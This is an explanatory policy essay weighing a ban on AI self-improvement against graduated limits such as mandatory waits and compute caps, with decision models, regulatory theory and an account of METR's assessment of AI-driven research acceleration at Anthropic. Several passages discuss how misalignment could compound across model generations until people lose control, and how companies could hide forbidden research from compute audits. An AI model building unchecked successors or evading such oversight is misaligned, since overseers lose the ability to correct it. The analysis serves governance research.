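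A rule that covers only a company's internal use would also let the company sell access to its new model during the wait, and a rival could use that model for AI research. The two AI Futures Project members therefore distinguish "internal-only" limits from "uniform" ones, which cover outside customers too. A uniform limit would require companies to identify customers doing AI research, and many of those customers' requests would look like ordinary programming. Lifland and colleagues already think auditors need to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming inside the companies.

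Developers in other countries could ignore an American wait. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a 90-day wait repeated over several generations could use up that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because American companies would have weaker models for Chinese companies to copy or steal. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect a domestic limit to slow China as well. Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which a wait does not reduce. Amodei wants Congress to protect that advantage with stricter controls on chips. If the controls failed, the argument that the United States could wait without falling behind China would be much weaker.

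### Changing the speed or postponing the start

A single delay, such as Anthropic's six weeks, postpones the start of a loop without changing how fast it runs afterwards. The same is true of a temporary pause that ends before AI takes over most of the research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that an early pause might add no time to the period when it would be most valuable, because nobody can predict when that period will come. It argues instead for caps that rise at an adjustable rate. An early pause would still be worthwhile if companies or legislators used it to finish something they needed before the loop began, such as better security or a permanent law.

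A cap on computing power slows AI progress from the day it takes effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors check the figures, and that research to make AI more capable gets no more than a fixed share of computing power. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for that research. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting this to 15% would roughly halve the pace of software progress even if labour stayed the same. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They are not very confident in the details, and they think a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking over.

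Halving the speed of the accelerating loop would double every figure for it in the table above. The ten-thousandfold gain would then take about 41 months, slightly longer than under a 90-day wait. Most of the cap's benefit comes earlier, since the tenfold gain would take 28 months instead of the 19 it takes under the wait. But the cap only delays the equation's asymptote, so the final doublings would still become extremely short. The cap also weakens as the company buys more chips. If the company's total supply nearly tripled every year, 15% of it would equal the original 64% after about 17 months, so officials would have to keep lowering the share to hold research computing power at its reduced level.

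Computing limits would also work if a software-only loop turned out to be impossible. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes there is no such loop. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. A compulsory wait would do much less without a software-only loop, because AI would not be speeding up its own development enough for a short wait to matter.

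The wait is more useful late in a fast loop, when generations would otherwise become very short. The two AI Futures Project members consider caps about as good as waits or slightly better. Ideally, they would use both, with a cap to slow research immediately and a wait for its longer-term effect on the loop.

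## Does a belief about speed settle the choice?

Two people can agree that a fast loop is likely and still disagree about a ban, because one of them thinks rival countries would ignore it. They may also disagree about how much harm a needless ban would do, or about whether slow progress is any safer. A small decision model helps to compare these beliefs, but it is only an illustration with invented numbers.

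### A model with four quantities

Suppose a legislature has to choose today between banning AI self-improvement and setting graduated limits. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability of a fast loop.
- *L* is the harm that a working ban would avoid if the loop is fast.
- *e* is the chance that the ban works.
- *C* is the benefit lost if progress is gradual and the ban was needless.

Assume for now that graduated limits are good enough under gradual progress and useless in a fast loop. The ban's expected gain is then *p* × *e* × *L*, and its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The gain is larger when

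*p* > *C* / (*eL* + *C*)

Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 5. If the ban has an even chance of working, it is the better choice once the probability of a fast loop passes 9%. If it has one chance in ten, the threshold is 33%. Someone who puts the probability of a fast loop at 10% and gives the ban an even chance should therefore support it, while someone who thinks a fast loop is three times as likely, at 30%, should oppose the ban if they give it only one chance in ten.

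Only the ratio of *L* to *C* affects the threshold, so the table shows three ratios.

| Chance that the ban works | Threshold for *p* if *L* is 2 × *C* | If *L* is 20 × *C* | If *L* is 1,000 × *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 83% | 33% | 1% |
| 2% | 96% | 71% | 5% |

*L* is an average over all fast loops, including those that turn out well. If a fast loop has one chance in ten of causing a catastrophe worth 1,000, *L* is 100. The last column fits the views of people who expect a fast loop to end in human extinction, and there even a ban that would probably fail is worth trying. The first column may fit the views of people who think AI could soon cure most major diseases. Many apparent disputes about speed may be about which column to use.

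The assumption that graduated limits are useless in a fast loop is too harsh, since a 90-day wait added more than a year to the accelerating loop in the earlier example. If the limits might also prevent the harm, their probability of doing so must be subtracted from *e*. If a ban works half the time and the limits work three times in ten, the ban is justified only when *p* is above 20%, rather than the 9% that applies when the limits are useless. If the limits work as often as the ban, no belief about speed can justify the ban.

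### Rival states and enforcement

Dario Amodei comes close to expecting a fast loop while rejecting a ban. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. By November he thought AI might soon be able to build its successors unaided, and that any company would be unwise to let it. But he still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. That objection would apply equally to a ban on self-improvement that only American companies obeyed.

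Favaro and Clark's essay for Anthropic gives practical reasons to doubt that a ban would hold. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use chips with many other purposes. A country or company that carried on in secret could take the lead. Countries have found ways to verify arms treaties before, but developing the methods and the trust behind them took decades. A company that paused alone would mostly change who was in front. Shengjia Zhao, one of the 1,386 employees who have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), adds that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

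Lifland also expects a fast loop but wants to pause AI research at once, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree more about whether a pause could lead to a lasting agreement than about speed.

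The model makes a failed ban look too harmless, because the ban costs nothing when the loop is fast and a rival ignores it. Suppose it does cost something, *D*, because the countries that obeyed have fallen behind the one that did not. The ban is then better when

*p* × (*eL* − (1 − *e*)*D*) > (1 − *p*) × *C*

With *D* at 20 and even odds that the ban works, the threshold rises only from 9% to 11%. If *e* is below one in six, for example one in ten, the bracket is negative and the ban is worse at every value of *p*. If *e* is below one in eight, greater confidence in a fast loop is a reason to oppose the ban more strongly, which reverses the usual pairing.

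The size of *D* depends on how much a country loses by slowing down. Parrack thinks pacing might slow the United States little or not at all overall, because its ninefold advantage in computing power becomes more valuable as AI improves. With more chips, a country can run more AI researchers and experiments, and put more AI workers into the economy and the armed forces. This supports a cap or a wait more than a ban, because a ban would stop American companies from using their extra chips for AI-led research, although they could still use them for everything else.

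Enforcement can also fail at home. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on companies reporting how they use their computing power and outsiders checking the reports. This is true even of a rule that never mentions chips, such as a wait, because a company can do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean think basic audits of company logs would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a slowdown would create. They estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

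An error of that size would matter more under a ban than under a cap, because a cap can work with roughly accurate audits but a ban requires auditors to find nearly all the forbidden research. Suppose the error lets a company use 6% of its computing power for forbidden research without anyone noticing. Under a 15% cap, the company could use 21% in total. By Tadepalli's formula, with labour unchanged, its software would then improve about 16% faster than the cap was meant to allow. Under a ban on all research to make AI more capable, a company that had used 64% for such research could secretly use 6% and still improve its software at about a third of the old pace, though this estimate applies the formula well outside ordinary conditions.

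Governments can raise *e*, but they cannot choose how fast a loop would naturally run. The Institute for Progress wants American officials to use their talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In the original model, with *p* at 20%, raising the ban's chance of working from 10% to 50% turns an expected loss of 2 into an expected gain of 6.

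### If gradual progress is dangerous too

A person could expect gradual progress and still want a ban because they think aligning very capable AI (giving it the goals its developers intend) is too hard to finish in any takeoff. In the model, this person thinks graduated limits might fail even when progress is slow, so the total chance of a disaster that only a ban could prevent, at either speed, has to pass the threshold. If they put the chance of a fast loop at 2% and the chance of such a disaster under gradual progress at 20%, the total is about 22%. That is high enough to favour a ban with a 50% chance of working, but not one with a 10% chance.

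No well-known advocate of a ban seems to hold exactly this view, since those who think alignment is that hard usually also expect fast progress. But several of these advocates use arguments that would hold at any speed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog too thick to show the edge. Häggström wants the driver to stop. To him, Amodei's first essay seemed like a proposal to slow to 50, and the 14-day wait like a proposal to slow to 85. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why a research ban?*, also make no claim about how quickly AI would improve itself.

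The metaphor assumes that going slowly teaches the driver nothing about where the edge is. If going slowly does help the driver see it, slowing down is a sensible way to find it. Amodei thinks that developers who make the right choices can make the risks "very small", which requires them to learn enough from each generation to make the next one safe. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement.

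Even if alignment requires many years of research, limits may be enough without a ban. If it requires ten years, limits that stretched the takeoff to fifteen would provide enough time. A ban becomes necessary if the limits would fail before the research is done, or if lessons from weaker systems would not apply to stronger ones.

One danger depends more on the number of generations than on their speed. Favaro and Clark warn that the occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. If nobody could check what each model had passed on, twenty generations in ten years could lead to the same loss of control as twenty in ten months. Slower progress would help only if people used the extra time to check.

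### Chips and ideas stored during a ban

Another objection is that a ban would make the eventual takeoff faster. Companies would keep buying chips and publishing ideas during the ban, and they could use them all at once when it ended or collapsed.

The accelerating loop from the earlier sections shows how large this effect could be. That example kept the stock of chips fixed, but suppose the stock triples every year and doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of progress. Without a ban, the series of doublings ends after about eleven and a half months. With a two-year ban, the loop starts with nine times as many chips, and the series ends about two months after the ban is lifted. The ban delays the end by more than fourteen months but shortens the loop by more than four fifths, so officials who expected to tighten limits as the loop developed would have only about two months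 to do it.

Few people, if any, seem to have made this objection in full. Lifland's estimate that postponing Anthropic's training run by six weeks while other research continued gained only two or three days gives it some support. That is evidence about storing ideas for a few weeks, but little evidence about storing chips for years. Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly accept the part about ideas, which is why they would forbid the research itself as well as large training runs.

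A ban would probably also lead companies to buy fewer chips, because they could use fewer for research. But they would still want chips to serve customers, and could switch those to research overnight if the ban ended.

Graduated limits store up progress in the same way. In an example disclosure from Larsen and Dean, moving computing power out of research on making AI more capable raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. If the limit lapsed, the company could move that computing power back. The objection is therefore mostly about how a restriction ends. A ban followed by a slowly rising cap would be safer than one that expires on a fixed date, and so would a cap that officials cannot remove all at once.

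### What general theories of regulation imply

Economists and legal scholars have studied similar choices for decades. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator who is unsure of the costs should set a price, such as a pollution tax, or fix the quantity directly. A tax lets each firm find its cheapest response, but nobody knows in advance how much pollution there will be. Weitzman showed that fixing the quantity is better if the benefits are more sharply curved than the costs, which roughly means that missing the right quantity slightly would do a lot of damage. One of his examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might bring too few, which would be a disaster, or far too many.

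If the danger from AI-led research rises steeply past some amount of it, Weitzman's result favours limiting the amount over charging for it. The result therefore counts against Sacks's suggestion of relying on product liability alone. Liability works like a price, since a company goes ahead whenever it expects to gain more than it would pay in damages. But the result does not help in choosing between a ban and a cap, because a ban is a cap set at zero.

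Weitzman wrote that the ideal instruction would be a "contingency message" telling firms what to do in every possible state of the world. He dismissed it as impractical because it would be expensive to write and hard to understand, often only the firms would know the facts, and planners would need a new one by the time they finished. Anyone drafting a graduated limit faces all of these problems. Weitzman also noted that the choice of instrument would stop mattering if planners could adjust it continually and firms responded at once. Gradual progress brings officials closer to that situation, while a fast self-improvement loop in effect leaves them stuck for longer with their first choice.

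Weitzman's mathematics assumes fairly small errors around a known best quantity, which poorly describes losing control of AI. It also covers only a single decision; Baldursson (2004) notes that the set-up is static and re-examines the question for decisions that firms cannot reverse.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares laws that specify in advance what is allowed with laws that leave a court or agency to decide after people act. The first kind are rules, such as "do not drive above 90 kilometres an hour", and the second are standards, such as "do not drive too fast for the conditions". Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to follow and apply. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

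Bright lines correspond only loosely to rules, and graduated limits only loosely to standards. The hypothetical cap in an earlier section changes every quarter, but it is a rule in Kaplow's sense because its formula for tests and acceleration is fixed in advance. Khanna's planned ban on models that "recursively self-improve" is partly a standard, because a court would have to decide what the phrase covers, and would do so only after a company had acted. Kaplow warns against confusing how detailed a law is with when its content is settled. People in the AI debate often make this mistake when they equate "simple" with "fixed in advance".

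Kaplow's analysis is a reason to settle the content of an AI law early if companies would otherwise guess wrong about what it forbids. But the analysis fits AI poorly in two respects. Standards deter people because a court can punish them later, which is little use if the harm is irreversible. And a law for millions of drivers has to be easy to look up, whereas an agency that supervises only a few AI companies could privately tell each company what a vague standard requires before the company starts an experiment.

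The theory closest to the argument for an early ban concerns irreversible decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers projects, such as developing a wilderness, that destroy something whose value nobody knows. It finds that this uncertainty can reduce the net benefit of going ahead, and that when it does, it generally justifies some restriction.

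For example, suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood is worth either 4 or 14 with equal probability. The valley's average value is 9, so a government that had to decide today would build. If it could wait and learn the valley's true value, it would build half the time and gain 10, and preserve the valley the other half and keep 14, for an average of 12. So waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than 2, even for a government that does not mind risk. Economists call this extra value from keeping the choice open "quasi-option value".

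The example favours restraint with AI if starting a self-improvement loop is irreversible and a decision to postpone it can be reversed. But waiting helps only if people learn something. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says that where ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". A ban might permit studies of existing models while forbidding the experiments that would show how fast a loop runs. A legislature could then wait for years and learn little about speed, although it might learn a good deal about alignment.

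Arrow and Fisher's valley also has only one owner, whereas other countries can start the loop while one country waits, and a lead they gain may be as irreversible as the loop itself. Some losses from delay are permanent too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore most clearly supports an international ban that funds or permits the research that would resolve the uncertainty, and that a legislature can lift afterwards.

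### A ban enacted in advance

A legislature could combine the two regimes in one law, with graduated limits that apply now and a ban triggered by evidence that a fast self-improvement loop has begun. Officials would then not have to draft or pass anything during the emergency.

Some existing proposals share features with a ban that takes effect only when a preset threshold is crossed. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 473* (2026) summarises a RAND strategy that urges the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, including "break-glass plans" for crises. The Institute for Progress's conditional plan also sets thresholds in advance, but crossing one would not trigger a ban. The institute expects that concrete thresholds could help people with different forecasts to compromise. A sceptic who thinks a fast loop is impossible gives up little by agreeing to a conditional ban, because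 they expect it never to take effect. The institute also fears that frightened politicians without a plan would turn to crude measures, such as a ban on data centres.

To compare this option with the other two, let *d* be the chance that the trigger detects a fast loop in time, and *f* the chance that it goes off by mistake when progress is gradual. The conditional ban's expected gain over limits alone is *p* × *d* × *e* × *L*, and its expected downside is (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*. The table keeps *L* at 100 and *C* at 5, with a 50% chance that a ban works and a 10% chance of a false alarm.

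| Chance of detecting the loop in time | Better than limits alone if *p* is above | Better than a ban now if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 47% |
| 50% | 2% | 15% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |

With a good detector, the conditional ban is the best option for almost anyone who is unsure about speed, whether they put the probability of a fast loop at 5% or 40%. As detection gets worse, the conditional ban is best for a narrower range of probabilities. That range disappears once the trigger is as likely to go off under gradual progress as in a fast loop, which leaves the original choice between banning and limiting, with its threshold of 9%.

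Doubts about enforcement widen the range, because a permanent ban that is unlikely to work gives up the same benefits for much less protection. If a ban has a one in ten chance of working and detection is 90% reliable, the conditional ban is best for any *p* between 5% and 82%.

The condition "in time" is hard to meet. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, with a fixed stock of chips, the rate at which software improves doubles after about ten months. If that doubling is the trigger, software is already four times as efficient as at the start when the trigger is reached. The table shows how efficient it becomes if officials then need more months to confirm the measurement, deal with any legal challenge and stop the research.

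| Months between the trigger and the halt | Software efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 6 | 23 times |
| 9 | 270 times |
| 10 | 7,000 times |

A six-month delay might be tolerable, but ten months would defeat the purpose of the ban. If the first doubling of efficiency took two months instead of six, the whole process would run three times as fast, and a delay of only three months would allow a 270-fold gain. Passing the ban in advance saves the 18 months the legislature would need but does not shorten the later steps. For a very fast loop, the chance of timely detection could be low even with accurate measurements, and there would then again be a case for a permanent ban.

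The graduated limits can make the trigger more useful by giving officials more time to act. Without a wait, the accelerating loop takes about ten months to go from the trigger to a ten-thousandfold gain. With a 90-day wait already in force, it takes about 16 months, from about month 20 to month 36.

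## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

A ban that takes effect when AI progress doubles in speed requires someone to measure that speed, and the companies hold most of the relevant figures. The fullest outside attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check either conclusion.

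### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

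Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this factor and said it would not have been surprised by one closer to 1.3 or 3.

Some accounts of the finding don't use its baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, which covers about nineteen months. AP (2026) compared the present pace with the pace a year earlier, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared it with the previous twelve months. The choice matters because Anthropic may have improved its models unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

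The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to combine many benchmarks into one score, since a single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from all the results together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks can therefore get a high score even if nobody tested it on the easy ones.

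METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

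The same test scores can imply either steady progress or a doubling of the pace, depending on how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. As a simplified example, suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 95% on the same test. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the models improved by almost the same amount each year. If most tasks are of middling difficulty and only a few are very hard, the last few percentage points require a much larger improvement. With the bell-shaped curve that such indices often use (the logistic distribution), the second year's improvement is about twice the first.

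The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations and did not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise may not be real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading.

Data on unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The internal models make that harder to believe, and including them raised the estimate from 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. METR knew when most employees had got access to each model, so it could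 place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

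The public figures are consistent with Anthropic having accelerated only slightly or almost tripled its pace. METR's overall judgement is firmer because it also saw measures of progress inside the training process, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It could list these subjects in a table but not publish the contents. However, METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

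Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Publishing the evidence would make checking easier, but publishing a method that speeds up AI research could speed it up everywhere. A government could still see the evidence in private, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena the company.

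METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

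### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic could have accelerated for reasons other than AI research automation, such as hiring more people, buying more chips or discovering a better training method. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls this estimate tentative, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

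If the acceleration factor is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds about 0.7 and everything else adds about 0.2. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as in the baseline period. The baseline period also included some AI help, since Anthropic introduced its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The total benefit of AI compared with having none could therefore be larger than these figures.

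Tadepalli disputes that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power, but a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. When Tadepalli counts this extra computing power separately, AI's share falls below half.

The formula Tadepalli uses for software progress shows how this can happen. If AI triples the effective amount of research labour while research computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its research computing power, progress becomes three times as fast, and the extra labour by itself explains only about two fifths of the increase. The effect of the extra chips could also be credited to AI, on the grounds that the company would not have bought them without it. That choice would not change the pace of progress, but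 it would change how much a cap on research computing power could slow it.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation. Anthropic may have made an advance in training similar to one OpenAI made a year earlier, and each company accelerated once as a result. Around the second half of 2024, OpenAI began using reinforcement learning (rewarding models for successful attempts) to train its models to reason at length before answering. Its models then started to improve about twice as fast on Epoch's index. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

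METR partly agrees, since it thinks non-AI factors played a large role in late 2025. It thinks AI has since become the main cause of the faster pace, but better training could instead have produced a permanently steeper trend, with AI assistance contributing much less than 80%. Anthropic redacted the reasons for METR's view, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

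### What Anthropic had said about its own pace

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research before. In February 2026 the company argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it.

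METR mainly criticized a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing made the results hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

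METR criticized the report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic addressed this possibility in its next report, in August, saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further improvement.

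METR also read the private version, which was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

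Anthropic's August claim compared its research progress with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas METR's November estimate compared Anthropic's progress with its earlier rate. On METR's rough figures, Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate and would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without the added help from AI. The added help therefore sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, so both the claim and the estimate could be true.

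Even so, AI sped up research more than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial speed-up. In late September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Activity and progress

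Companies most readily publish figures on how much work their AI does. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges and has greatly increased the amount of code merged. Anthropic reported in an essay that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though elsewhere in the essay it compares the output with the average for 2021 to 2025. In September the company said that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

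By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An agent workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measure does not count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to a model. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless idea adds as much to the total as one that finds something important in the same time.

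Neither company says that progress has risen in proportion. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments, but that the many possible bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from rising as fast. OpenAI thinks it has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) separates inputs such as agent use from outputs such as experiments, and includes OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index.

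AI can speed up one task far more than it speeds up a whole project, which partly explains the gap between activity and progress. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the researcher finishes the same project about 1.8 times faster. A larger speed-up can matter even less if it applies to a smaller share of the work. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model rewrites the code that trains a small AI system to make that code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If such work took a tenth of a project's time, doing it 52 times faster would speed up the whole project by only 11%.

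Researchers also do more of the work that AI has made easier, including tasks they once would not have thought worth doing. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not otherwise have spent that long on them.

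The quality of AI-written code also varies. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the projects' automatic tests. Anthropic says Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by mid-2026.

Measures of activity can still be informative. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic has also measured its models' judgement. It selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because the researcher had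 erred in every case, these results do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, but they do show improvement between models.

### Asking researchers how much AI helps

Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work, without AI, to match what they now achieve with it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, informal emoji polls on the company's Slack gave an average of about twelve times. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

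A labour uplift of twelve does not contradict an acceleration factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explains how the two can fit together:

1. Capabilities depend on both better software and more training computing power. If software accounts for between half and two thirds of normal progress, and chips keep growing at the old rate, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because it is uncertain how much AI has contributed.
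2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two are about equally important, labour must rise by the square of the desired gain, or between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing merely to sustain the new pace. Cotra puts the uplift needed today at about 10.

This calculation shows that the staff's answers are possible, but it is weak evidence that they are correct. It assumes that the acceleration factor is about two and that AI causes most of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half, the uplift needed is much smaller.

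Even before the October polls, other people doubted that the uplift was large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold claim literally, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its staff could do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast. The post calls this very unlikely. A commenter on the LessWrong version guesses that the true multiplier was about 1.55 for Mythos and 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.5.

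A 2025 METR trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work. Experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, assigned at random. They took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them faster. The trial used models from early 2025, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models appear to speed developers up materially.

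METR can no longer measure the effect well in this way, partly because developers become less willing to work without AI as it gets more useful. Some refused to join the follow-up study, or kept tasks out of it, for this reason. In its February update on the trial, METR (2026) says its new estimate is therefore probably too low and likely misses the people who use AI most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some participants. Other developers now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on each task is a worse measure of how much they get done.

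### Evidence from outside the companies

Outside groups such as METR can test public models without a company's permission. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic, time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

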